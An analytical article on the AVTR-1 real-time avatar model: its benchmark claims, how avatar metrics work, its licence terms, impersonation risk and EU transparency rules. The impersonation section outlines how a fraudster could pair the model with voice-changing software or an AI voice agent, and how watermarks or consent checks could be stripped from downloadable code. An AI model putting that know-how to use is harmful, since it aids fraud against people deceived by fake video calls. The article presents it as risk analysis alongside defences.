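Avaturn introduced AVTR-1 on Product Hunt as the "best real-time avatar model in the world". Sherman more carefully claimed a new state of the art "on key benchmarks", but he didn't name them. The launch team also told a commenter that AVTR-1's results "match or exceed proprietary competitors", but gave no figures. Avaturn's model card lists chunk times but no quality scores.

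Sherman referred readers to a technical report with "reproducible benchmarks" as evidence. The report cited in the model card has a different title from the one Kravtsov and colleagues published in September, so the results behind the May claim may differ from those in the September report.

The September results are good, but they support less than Avaturn claimed at launch. AVTR-1 did best overall among the three tested systems that take both the avatar's voice and the other speaker's as input. It doesn't come first on any of the thirteen standard scores for picture, lip-sync and listening when compared with all the tested systems, including four that take only the avatar's voice. The test included no commercial avatars, so it can't show that AVTR-1 matches proprietary competitors.

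### How researchers score avatars

Lip-sync scores usually come from SyncNet, a network trained on real video to measure how well mouth movements match sound. It compares a fifth of a second of video with the same length of audio and returns a distance, which is small when the two match. To score a video, a program shifts the audio earlier and later relative to the picture and measures the distance at each offset.

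Sync-D is the smallest distance across the offsets tested, so lower is better. Sync-C is the typical distance minus the smallest one, so higher is better. If the distance is usually 10 but drops to 7 at the best alignment, Sync-D is 7 and Sync-C is 3. A mouth that opens and closes at random produces no clear drop at any offset, so its Sync-C is close to zero.

A face-recognition network is used to score identity by comparing the generated face with the real person's, and 1 is a perfect match. Picture quality is harder to define, so two common scores, FID and FVD, measure how much a collection of generated video differs from a collection of real video. Both convert the video into lists of numbers for the comparison, but FID uses single frames and FVD uses short clips. Lower is better for both.

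A face that hardly moves can still score well on similarity and picture quality. In *Livatar-1*'s tests, an older system called SadTalker got the highest scores for image quality and for similarity to the original picture, ahead of even real video. But it scored only 0.08 for motion, against 0.66 for real video, and viewers chose Livatar over it in about 95% of comparisons.

Researchers therefore also measure variety of movement, usually as variance or as the range of poses a face goes through. The usual target is the value for real people. Alternatively, researchers can ask people which video they prefer. This comes closest to what a customer cares about, but it is expensive, and the answer depends on the clips and the question.

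### Avaturn's test of seven systems

Kravtsov and colleagues tested the systems on 184 recordings from Seamless Interaction, a collection of two-person conversations. The recordings last about four minutes each and total 11.9 hours, a much longer test than most in the field. For each recording, the team kept one person's video, had every system generate the other person's video from their recorded voice, and compared the result with the real video.

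| System | Takes the user's voice | FID | FVD | Identity | Sync-D | Sync-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVTR-1 | Yes | 14.3 | 76.8 | 0.94 | 7.08 | 3.28 |
| DyStream | Yes | 43.1 | 119.4 | 0.87 | 6.57 | 3.21 |
| Avatar Forcing | Yes | 14.4 | 85.8 | 0.77 | 7.32 | 2.41 |
| SoulX Pro | No | 9.4 | 53.6 | 0.93 | 7.35 | 3.09 |
| SoulX Lite | No | 12.1 | 89.3 | 0.91 | 6.74 | 3.38 |
| FLOAT | No | 11.7 | 83.2 | 0.90 | 6.99 | 2.93 |
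| Ditto | No | 16.0 | 113.6 | 0.95 | 7.12 | 3.11 |

Among the three systems that take both voices as input, AVTR-1 has the best score on every metric except Sync-D. But its FID is only 0.1 better than Avatar Forcing's, and Kravtsov and colleagues give no margin of error for any of these scores.

SoulX Pro scores clearly better than AVTR-1 on FID and FVD, and SoulX Lite scores better on both lip-sync measures. SoulX's developers also describe it as a real-time system, so it competes directly with AVTR-1 for the title of best real-time avatar model. AVTR-1 is more consistent than either version of SoulX, ranking second on three of the five scores and fourth on the other two.

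Two of the rivals, including Avatar Forcing, may have been at a disadvantage. Avatar Forcing normally generates at most 30 seconds of video, and Kravtsov and colleagues raised its limit to 600 seconds to cover whole conversations. Its low identity score may come from running it so far beyond its intended length. They also say they gave it the user's voice but don't mention giving it video of the user's face, which it was designed to use.

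DyStream was trained on clips of about eight seconds and requires the face to be cropped to a fixed position and size. Its FID is more than twice as high as any other system's, which could partly reflect the framing of the picture rather than the quality of the face.

AVTR-1's avatars move their heads little, which may also raise its identity score, because a face is easier to match to the photo when it stays at nearly the same angle.

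### Listening scores that don't measure listening

Kravtsov and colleagues also report that AVTR-1 leads the other two-voice systems on most listening scores, but this depends on the software used to measure the face. With a face tracker called EMOCA, AVTR-1 leads on six of eight scores. With LivePortrait's motion extractor, it leads on four and trails on the four that measure variety.

The comparison with the one-voice systems reveals a bigger problem. The first two scores in this table compare the avatar with a real listener in the same conversation, and lower is better. The correlation gap measures how differently the avatar's face and the real listener's face move in relation to the speaker's. The paired distance compares the overall movement patterns of both people together. Both scores cover only facial expression.

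| System | Takes the user's voice | Correlation gap | Paired distance | R-DGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoulX Pro | No | 0.071 | 24.26 | 0.18 |
| SoulX Lite | No | 0.077 | 25.67 | −0.22 |
| AVTR-1 | Yes | 0.083 | 25.98 | 0.57 |
| Ditto | No | 0.092 | 35.02 | 0.06 |
| Avatar Forcing | Yes | 0.109 | 37.51 | 0.32 |
| FLOAT | No | 0.117 | 34.09 | 0.01 |
| DyStream | Yes | 0.128 | 40.87 | 0.48 |
| Real listener | – | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |

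Both versions of SoulX beat AVTR-1 on these two scores, even though they receive silence instead of the user's voice while the user talks. A system can evidently score well by moving like a typical quiet person.

The last column is Kravtsov and colleagues' own attempt to solve this, the Reference-Based Directed Granger Gain (R-DGG). It is the measure behind their finding that the user's speech helps to predict the avatar's movements. The calculation goes roughly like this:

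1. A simple statistical model predicts the listener's current movement from the listener's own recent movement and sound and from the speaker's recent movement.
2. A second model also gets the speaker's recent speech. The gain is the natural logarithm of the first model's squared error divided by the second's.
3. The program repeats this 100 times with the speaker's recording shifted by at least four seconds, and subtracts the average gain from the real one. Extra data can reduce the error by chance, and this removes that effect.

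The models test for the patterns that connect speech and movement in real listeners, so the same standard applies to every system. Kravtsov and colleagues also paired speakers with real listeners from other conversations, whose movements look natural but can't be responses to those speakers. These pairs scored −0.11, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, as it should when the movements are unrelated to the speech.

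The scores are in units of one ten-thousandth, and even with real listeners, the speaker's words and tone reduce the prediction error by only about 0.007%. AVTR-1 has the highest score of the seven systems, but its 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.98 and DyStream's from 0.06 to 0.93. Kravtsov and colleagues say the intervals overlap too much to rank the three systems that take both voices. They also warn that R-DGG doesn't measure how good the listening is; an avatar that frowned whenever the user laughed could score well.

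### When avatars outscore real speech

Most papers on talking faces report Sync-C on HDTF, a collection of high-quality videos of people talking. Chen and Liu tested DyStream on 100 of its clips. *Livatar-1* reports the same scores as their paper for real video and four older systems, to three decimal places, so the two papers almost certainly used the same clips. Haiyang Liu is an author of both. The last column below comes from Livatar's user study.

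| Video | Sync-C | Share of viewers who preferred it to Livatar |
|---|---|---|
| Livatar | 8.50 | – |
| Sonic | 8.50 | 42.4% |
| DyStream, with the whole recording | 8.14 | not tested |
| DyStream, with 80 ms of later audio | 7.67 | not tested |
| Real video | 7.61 | not tested |
| Hallo3 | 6.81 | 26.8% |
| Real3DPortrait | 6.81 | 6.8% |
| SadTalker | 6.70 | 4.5% |

Three systems score well above real people on Sync-C. Real speakers' lips already match their speech as well as lips can, so the higher scores must reflect something other than realism. The systems probably score higher because real speakers mumble, turn away and barely open their mouths on some sounds, while a trained network tends to produce the clear, typical lip shapes that SyncNet recognizes most easily.

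Developers also optimize for the score. Chen and Liu removed training clips with low SyncNet scores, then chose DyStream's guidance weights by comparing Sync-C across a grid of settings. Both steps are reasonable ways to get good lip-sync, but they make a high Sync-C weaker independent evidence of it.

A second problem is that Sync-C ignores head movement. Hallo3 and Real3DPortrait have the same Sync-C, but viewers preferred Hallo3 to Livatar about four times as often as they preferred Real3DPortrait to Livatar. Real3DPortrait hardly moves the head. Sync-C is good at catching plainly broken lip-sync, but it is a poor way to choose between systems that all score above 7. Chen and Liu, for example, got a score of 1.7 from a system with almost no later audio.

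### Which published systems can be ranked

Livatar and DyStream are the easiest pair to compare because they share a test set, on which Livatar leads by 0.37. But both papers also include a reproduction of INFP, the older two-voice system, which scored 7.36 in one and 6.89 in the other. These two reproductions of the same system, tested on the same clips, differ by more than Livatar's lead, so that lead is weak evidence about which design is better.

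The two systems also work under different conditions. DyStream's 8.14 comes from a version that had access to the whole recording, which a live call can't provide. Livatar generates 24 frames at a time, which is nearly a second of video at 25 frames a second. Its advertised delay of 0.17 seconds is the time it takes to compute those frames. If it has to collect the matching audio first, as systems that work in chunks normally do, the user waits much longer.

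Vidu S1, a video generator from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Shengshu, is harder to compare with AVTR-1. It lets users direct a character by voice while the character is on screen, and it generates 42 frames a second at 960 by 540 pixels using several RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. In *Vidu S1*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also tested it on HDTF, but they reported Sync-D instead of Sync-C and didn't specify which clips they used.

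| System | Real time | Identity | Sync-D | Video quality (DOVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu S1 | Yes | 0.9192 | 7.85 | 0.566 |
| HeyGen | Yes | 0.9191 | 8.04 | 0.486 |
| LemonSlice | Yes | 0.8407 | 7.92 | 0.520 |
| Live Avatar | Yes | 0.8127 | 8.45 | 0.564 |
| Kling Avatar 2.0 | No | 0.8688 | 8.16 | 0.541 |

DOVER is an automatic rating of how good a video looks, and higher is better. Vidu S1 comes first in every column, though it leads HeyGen on identity by just 0.0001. The table is still useful because it includes commercial services, which Avaturn's test doesn't.

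Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare Vidu S1 with three commercial avatars on the team's own 500 examples, each with an instruction for an action such as a thumbs-up. Raters preferred Vidu S1 to HeyGen and LemonSlice every time for control over the character. According to the paper, neither service follows such instructions, so the result mostly confirms that Vidu S1 has a feature they lack.

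AVTR-1's scores don't belong in these tables because scores aren't comparable across test sets. DyStream got a Sync-C of 8.14 on HDTF but only 3.21 in Avaturn's test, because Avaturn's recordings are four-minute conversations in which each person is silent for long stretches, and SyncNet has nothing to match during silence. Comparing AVTR-1's 3.28 with DyStream's 8.14 would wrongly suggest that AVTR-1 is far behind, when it scored slightly higher in the only test that included both. It would be equally wrong to compare Sync-D scores and conclude that AVTR-1, at 7.08, is comfortably ahead of Vidu S1.

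### Tests based on conversations

An avatar could do well on all these scores and still be unpleasant to talk to. VideoFDB, a benchmark by Mazumdar and colleagues, is meant to test conversation more directly. It has 237 clips from real video calls, each centred on one of 11 kinds of event, such as a laugh, an interruption or a pause for thought. A program plays the user's side of each clip to the system and records the response, which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 5.

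The tests of avatars used Gemini 2.5 Flash Native as the voice agent, with a face from either Anam or a company called Keyframe.

| | Fluency | Matches the user's mood | Suitable nonverbal cues | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 4.42 | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.92 |
| Gemini with Anam | 3.48 | 3.21 | 1.71 | 2.80 |
| Gemini with Keyframe | 3.43 | 2.60 | 1.13 | 2.39 |

Both avatars do worst on nonverbal cues. Mazumdar and colleagues attribute this to the design of such avatars, which move in response to the agent's speech and so have no speech to respond to while the user is talking. They conclude that the field needs either a single model for the whole conversation or an avatar that can move independently of its own speech. AVTR-1 attempts the second option. It wasn't included in the test, but running it on VideoFDB with the same voice agent and a different face would be a good way to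 find out whether its listening helps.

However, GPT-4o judges from a timed transcript and descriptions written by other AI models, not from the video itself, so it can't give credit for a small nod that the descriptions leave out. That may be part of why even real people scored only 3.18 for nonverbal cues. Mazumdar and colleagues checked their ratings with three judge models, and pairs of judges were within one point of each other 77% to 89% of the time. That agreement is good enough to separate people from avatars but rather loose for the 0.41 gap between Anam and Keyframe.

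Tavus tested Griffin, which it announced on 1 October 2026, more directly. People made a one-minute video call with Griffin without knowing what it was, and 48% believed they had talked to a real person. For earlier systems, including Tavus' own, the figure was at most 2%. Tavus calls Griffin the first model to pass a real-time video Turing test.

The jump from 2% to 48% is large enough to suggest that Griffin is a real advance, even though Tavus ran the study on its own product. The 48% is harder to interpret by itself, because people who expect a trick may doubt a real person too. If callers accept a real person 95% of the time under the same conditions, Griffin's rate is only about half as high, but if they do so 60% of the time, the two are close.

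A stronger design includes this comparison. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then decide which was which. If people couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the AI as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been told to act like a particular kind of person, 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Jones and Bergen also registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

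Griffin's result also can't serve as a benchmark for AVTR-1 on its own, because Griffin generates the words and the voice and controls the timing of speech, as well as animating the face. If AVTR-1 failed the same test, the cause could easily be a slow or stilted voice agent paired with it.

### The field since May 2026

Avaturn's competitors have kept releasing models. Vidu S1 appeared in July. A model with downloadable weights followed in August, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Avatar-Forever* (2026) describes it as keeping the person's identity and movement consistent through long conversations and songs. It builds on a video model with 22 billion parameters, more than 140 times as many as AVTR-1's motion generator. Griffin appeared in October, though only selected testers could use its first version.

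None of the three is in Avaturn's September comparison. So even if AVTR-1 was the best real-time avatar model in May, there is no evidence that it still is. Its small size is a more durable advantage, since a model with 22 billion parameters won't fit on the gaming cards that run AVTR-1.

Other developers also describe their models as state of the art. Chen and Liu claim state-of-the-art lip-sync for DyStream, whose weights are also available, and Tavus announced Phoenix-4.5 as "A New State of the Art in Real-Time Human Rendering". Each developer chose which rivals and scores to include in its own comparison.

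Sherman's proposed leaderboard would address this problem. He wanted it to be public and "vendor-neutral", and he argued that open competition is the only way for the field to improve quickly. Tavus' *Avatar Arena* (2026), from the same month as AVTR-1's launch, describes a similar system. Participants from Prolific, an online research panel, have two unscripted video calls of about 90 seconds each with different avatars. The order is random, the interface is identical, and the companies' names stay hidden until the end. Participants then say which avatar they preferred overall, which seemed more human, which was easier to talk to and which they would talk to again.

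This ranking is better designed than any of the automatic scores, because people judge a live conversation and can't favour a brand. But its description is on the website of a company that sells avatars, which is a drawback because competitors are supposed to trust the ranking. Ninety seconds is also too short to reveal drift or repetitive nodding, and the AVTR-1 launch team said its goal is an avatar people can talk to for hours.

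### A test that would settle the claim

Avaturn's claim is testable, and the open weights make it easier to test than most. A fair comparison would need the following:

1. Every system gets the same portraits and the same conversations. The conversations should be new recordings, so that no developer can have trained on them.
2. The audio arrives at normal speed and in identical packets. A system can wait for as much later audio as it wants, but it has to show each frame within a fixed limit, say half a second after the matching sound arrives. AVTR-1 would meet this limit on average, though not always.
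3. Systems with downloadable weights all run on the same graphics card. Commercial services run on their own servers, so they need a separate ranking that also shows the price per minute.
4. Raters also judge the real video, compressed in the same way, and a real listener taken from a different conversation. The first shows the best score a system could hope for. The second shows whether raters notice when a listener isn't responding to the speaker.
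5. Raters compare two videos at a time without knowing where they come from, and judge talking and listening separately.

The test should end with live calls of at least ten minutes, using the same voice agent for every avatar. Recorded clips can't show whether a slow reaction feels awkward to the person waiting for it.

A preference study also needs enough comparisons to detect a difference. If people truly prefer one system 60% of the time, about 190 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance requires about 780. Ratings from the same person aren't fully independent, so a study that collects several per person would need more.

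AVTR-1 would be state of the art if it met the delay limit and raters preferred it to every other system that met the limit. SoulX looks like a serious rival on a data-centre GPU, at least for talking. AVTR-1 would have a much better chance on an RTX 4060 Ti, where many of the larger models can't run at all.

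## What the licences allow, and the risk of impersonation

A company that wants to build a product on AVTR-1 needs permission to use every part of it, and the parts have different licences. Two of them don't allow any commercial use without a further licence. In his launch post on Product Hunt, Sherman described the model as "Free for personal, research, and any commercial use under $10M in annual revenue", which is accurate for the weights but not for the whole package.

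### The terms for each part

Avaturn's model card gives these terms:

| Part | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AVTR-1 weights and sample avatars | AVTR-1 Community License | Free below $10 million in annual revenue, by agreement with Avaturn at or above it |
| Avaturn Streamer | PolyForm Noncommercial 1.0.0 | Needs a separate licence at any revenue |
| Face detector and landmark model from InsightFace | Non-commercial research only | Needs a licence from InsightFace |
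| HuBERT, MODNet and the grid-sampling plugin | Apache-2.0 | Free |
| LivePortrait's networks, in Ditto's converted copies | MIT for the original, Apache-2.0 for the copies | Free |

Apache-2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. The model card lists HuBERT under Apache-2.0 without distinguishing the original from Avaturn's fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version may therefore be free for anyone to reuse.

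InsightFace is a face-analysis project, and two of its models find the face in the portrait. Sherman's post doesn't mention the restriction on commercial use, but the model card lists the commercial terms under the heading "Commercial use (once InsightFace is replaced)". Avaturn promised to replace the two models in a future release. The restriction was still on the card on 8 June, and Avaturn doesn't appear to have announced a replacement since, so a company should check the current code before launching anything.

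Developers can also replace the models. The card suggests MediaPipe, a free toolkit from Google. The new detector can be slower, because it runs only once per portrait. The main risk is that it may crop the face slightly differently from the way LivePortrait's networks are designed for. Developers can check this by comparing a few videos.

Avaturn Streamer is harder to replace because it handles the timing of the whole conversation. When a Product Hunt commenter asked why Avaturn had opened its model, the team replied that it had also released the streamer "so our competitors can use it for better streaming". But under the PolyForm licence, those competitors, as businesses, would first have to buy a commercial licence from Avaturn.

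### A student, a small company and a large one

A student can use the whole package for a thesis without paying. The PolyForm licence counts private study, hobby projects and work at schools and universities as non-commercial. The terms for InsightFace, the face detector, cover only research, so a student who makes a talking avatar of a friend for a birthday party should, strictly speaking, use a different one. The friend also has to agree, because the model card requires explicit, informed consent from anyone identifiable.

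A language school with $2 million in revenue could use the weights for free to build an avatar for conversation practice, but it would have to license or replace both the InsightFace models and Avaturn Streamer. If it replaced both, it would pay no licence fees, only its developers' wages. For recorded lessons, it wouldn't need the streamer, and replacing the face detector might be enough.

A company with $50 million in revenue needs an agreement with Avaturn for the weights as well, even for a small pilot that earns nothing, because the limit is based on the company's revenue. The model card gives an email address for these agreements but no price. The hosted service may be simpler for a company this size, since it avoids having to license each part separately.

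Companies near the limit should check which revenue counts, because the limit has been described in two ways. The model card refers to annual revenue, while Chris Messina, who submitted AVTR-1 to Product Hunt, wrote that it is free for businesses "under $10M ARR". ARR is annual recurring revenue, which covers subscriptions and similar income. A company with $8 million from subscriptions and $3 million from one-off projects is therefore under the limit by ARR but over it by annual revenue. A start-up that expects to grow past $10 million should also ask Avaturn for its price before its product depends on the model.

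### Why "open source" is the wrong term

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, requires a licence to let anyone use the software for any purpose, including business. Its October 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires developers to describe their training data, though not to publish it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, and developers must say where to get any public data.

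AVTR-1 doesn't meet these definitions. Its licence treats large companies differently and bans some uses, and Avaturn hasn't named the sources of its training videos. Dropping the revenue limit alone would therefore not make it open source.

On launch day, Avaturn described AVTR-1 in the opening line of its model card as "a flow-matching-based autoregressive model for live dialogue". By 8 June it had changed this to "an open source real time avatar model", although the licence terms on the card were the same.

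Other avatar developers have released weights on freer terms. Sber, a Russian bank, published the code and weights of its Kandinsky Avatar models under the MIT licence in November. The models make talking videos from a photo and an audio recording. VerKo (2026), in *Оживить фото и заставить говорить*, reports that developers can use them in commercial projects for free. *TAVR*, a talking-avatar model from Avaturn's commercial rival HeyGen Research, has an Apache licence. These models may not be substitutes for AVTR-1 on a live call, but a company that only needs recorded videos could use one of them to avoid Avaturn's restrictions.

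### What one photo changes

Fraudsters were using fake video calls well before AVTR-1. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

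Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage of the people they imitated. The fake colleagues gave the employee instructions but didn't hold a real conversation, so an unexpected question might have exposed them.

A live avatar model removes that weakness. It also needs less material, since one photo from a company website or a social network is enough to create the face. A fraudster could speak through voice-changing software while the model animates the photo to match. With AVTR-1, the picture would lag the fraudster's speech by about half a second, plus any delay from the voice software. If the sound were delayed to match the picture, the lag would look like a slow connection.

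The fraudster could also connect an AI voice agent to run the conversation. Replies would then take closer to two seconds, but one person could run many calls at once with enough graphics cards. This worries me more than better image quality would, because the time a person must spend on each victim is one of the main limits on this kind of fraud.

AVTR-1 provides only the face, so an impersonator still needs a convincing voice and enough knowledge of the person to answer questions. Fraudsters already had other options, including Ditto, a public tool that animates a photo from speech. AVTR-1 is more useful to them because it also animates the face while the other person is speaking and includes software for live conversation.

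Someone who suspects a video call is fake could ask the other person to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of their face, which AVTR-1 cannot do on request. But this is a poor long-term defence, because a fraudster can use other software that copies a real actor's movements, and models such as Vidu S1 already perform gestures on command. It is safer to hang up and call the person on a number you already have. A company can also require a second person to approve large payments.

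People can't rely on noticing something wrong with the face, either. In Tavus' test, 48% of callers took its Griffin model for a real person.

### The bans and who can enforce them

Avaturn's licence bans non-consensual deepfakes and impersonation. It also prohibits content intended to harm or harass, the exploitation of minors, automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights, and military or weapons applications. The model card makes whoever deploys the model responsible for getting consent and following privacy, biometric and publicity laws.

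Some of these bans fit the model better than others. The ban on automated legal decisions would matter if a benefits office used AVTR-1 as the face of a system that rejects claims. The military ban could also cover harmless uses, such as an army language course taught by an avatar.

These rules may come from a template. The RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend* is a tool for writing AI licences with clauses on acceptable behaviour, meant to reduce misuse. It lists the restrictions in an "Attachment A", as AVTR-1's licence does.

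Avaturn can't do much to enforce the bans once someone has the files. The model runs on the user's own computer, so the company can't reliably see which portraits people use, and it can't take the weights back. It could sue someone who breaks the licence or ask a website to remove a copy, but it would first have to find out who was responsible. The bans are also unlikely to deter someone who is already planning to steal $25 million.

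The bans are more useful against ordinary businesses. If a marketing agency animates a celebrity without permission, Avaturn can identify the agency and sue it. The person in the photo usually isn't a party to the licence and would have to rely on privacy, publicity or fraud law instead.

The third-party build on Hugging Face requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept the AVTR-1 Community License before downloading. This at least makes them aware of the rules and leaves a record. Avaturn's quick-start instructions have no such step. But even a strict check would only slow people down, because they could open accounts under false names or get the files from someone else.

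Avaturn can close an account or refuse a portrait on its hosted service, but anyone it turns away can still download the weights.

### Watermarks and consent checks

Neither the model card nor the outside build's list of files mentions a watermark in the video or a check that the person in the portrait has consented to its use. The software could still have either, since a simple watermark needs only a few lines of code, but a company shouldn't assume that AVTR-1 marks its output.

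Consent depends on the user's honesty. Avaturn's team told a commenter on Product Hunt that people could make their own characters. Sherman described the included portraits as "license-cleared", so using one is the easiest way to avoid a consent problem.

Adding a consent check and a watermark would help, but less than on a hosted service. The operator of a hosted service can require a short video in which the person agrees and reads out a random phrase. In downloadable software, a user who can edit the code can delete that check, along with any watermark the software adds after generating the image. Developers can train some models to put a watermark into everything they generate, which is harder to remove. But AVTR-1's final pixels come from LivePortrait's decoder, so a user could replace a watermarking version with the original, which is available elsewhere.

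A default watermark would still be worth having. Most people don't modify software they download, so it would mark the output of honest or careless users. It would also save businesses work, because EU law now requires many of them to mark AI-generated video.

### The case for releasing the weights

The most immediate benefit is lower cost. One Product Hunt commenter, who was building a voice interface for AI agents, had tried Tavus and found it too expensive. Another, who makes educational videos about finance, wrote that per-minute prices had ruled out avatars for independent creators and that free weights change the economics. Developers with their own graphics card can experiment for hours without paying by the minute.

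The licences reduce that benefit. If the finance channel earns money, its owner still has to settle licensing with InsightFace before using AVTR-1. But this is a small obstacle compared with building an avatar model from scratch, and it would disappear if Avaturn made the replacement it promised.

Privacy may matter more to some organisations. A clinic that runs AVTR-1 on its own server can avoid sending patients' voices to an outside avatar company. But it also has to run the voice agent itself, or the audio will still go to another company.

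Open weights also let outsiders check Avaturn's claims and run tests it hasn't published, such as comparing lip-sync quality across languages. Researchers who build deepfake detectors can generate as many examples as they need. With a hosted service, they would need the company's permission or a budget for API calls, and the company could change the model during the study.

A developer who released his first real-time avatar program in 2008 predicted in the launch thread that the release would make the large avatar companies review their prices. One reason Avaturn's team gave for the release is that it thinks the market could be ten times as large and that more developers would help the market grow.

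I think these benefits are a good reason to release a model like AVTR-1. They go mostly to people who couldn't otherwise afford the technology or inspect it, while a capable fraudster already had alternatives. But the argument gets weaker as models improve. A downloadable model that combined a convincing face with a cloned voice and good conversation would help fraudsters much more than AVTR-1 does, and its developer couldn't withdraw it after seeing the damage.

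### What the EU requires

A commenter on Product Hunt asked whether Avaturn wants people to think its avatars are real or to be told up front that they are AI. The team, apparently in reply, said its goal "isn't to trick people into thinking they're talking to a real human". It didn't say whether developers should always disclose that an avatar is AI, which they usually have to do in the EU.

The rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the rules mean.

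Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A shop that builds a support avatar with AVTR-1 and puts it on its own website is both, so it has to consider all four duties:

| Duty | Who has it | What it means for a live avatar |
|---|---|---|
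| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | A clear notice by the start of the conversation |
| Mark generated content | Provider | A machine-readable mark in the picture and sound, and a way to detect it |
| Tell people about emotion recognition | Deployer | A notice if the system identifies users' emotions |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A label people can see or hear without special tools |

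The first duty doesn't apply when it's obvious that people are talking to AI, but the European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A realistic avatar that serves the public is unlikely to qualify. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough notice, and neither is calling the avatar an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but an avatar that gives health or financial advice will probably need to repeat it.

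The system also has to disclose that it is AI when someone asks. With AVTR-1, the developer has to put this rule in the voice agent's instructions.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed. The Commission's guidelines mention exceptions for "real-time ephemeral interactive sessions", which may cover some live avatar calls. A company that records its calls or publishes clips from them shouldn't rely on these exceptions without legal advice.

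Marking also requires a working detector, so a hidden watermark that nobody else can read isn't enough. The provider can use another company's marking technology but remains responsible for the result. A voluntary code of practice gives companies more detailed guidance. The Commission published it on 10 June, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* (2026).

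The third duty probably doesn't apply to AVTR-1 on its own, because the model reacts to the user's voice without identifying an emotion. A developer who adds emotion-recognition software has to tell users about it. The Act also generally bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and Avaturn promotes its avatars for sales training and education.

According to the European Commission, the deepfake duty also covers realistic avatars of people who don't exist, as long as they could plausibly exist and viewers might take them for real. Consent doesn't remove the duty. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. A permanent on-screen "AI avatar" label could probably satisfy both this duty and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

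Under the Act, private individuals don't have to label deepfakes they make for purely personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. Avaturn's licence is stricter because it requires consent even for personal use. The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use only for scientific research, so a student's thesis project may fall outside Article 50.

Avaturn's own duties are less clear. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems, and the Commission says that developers of free and open-source components don't have to comply with it. The weights alone look like a component, but Avaturn also released the software to run them as a live avatar. Avaturn's licence may also be too restrictive to count as free and open-source. The Commission's guidelines, citing the Act, describe open-source releases as ones that users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute". For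 its hosted avatars, Avaturn offers a working system under its own name, so it has a provider's duties if it serves customers in the EU.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are separate and could cover, for example, an avatar that screens job applicants. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 but left Article 50 in force.

Breaking Article 50 carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the Act uses the lower of the two limits. The language school with $2 million in revenue would face a maximum fine of about $60,000, far more than the cost of putting a label on the screen.
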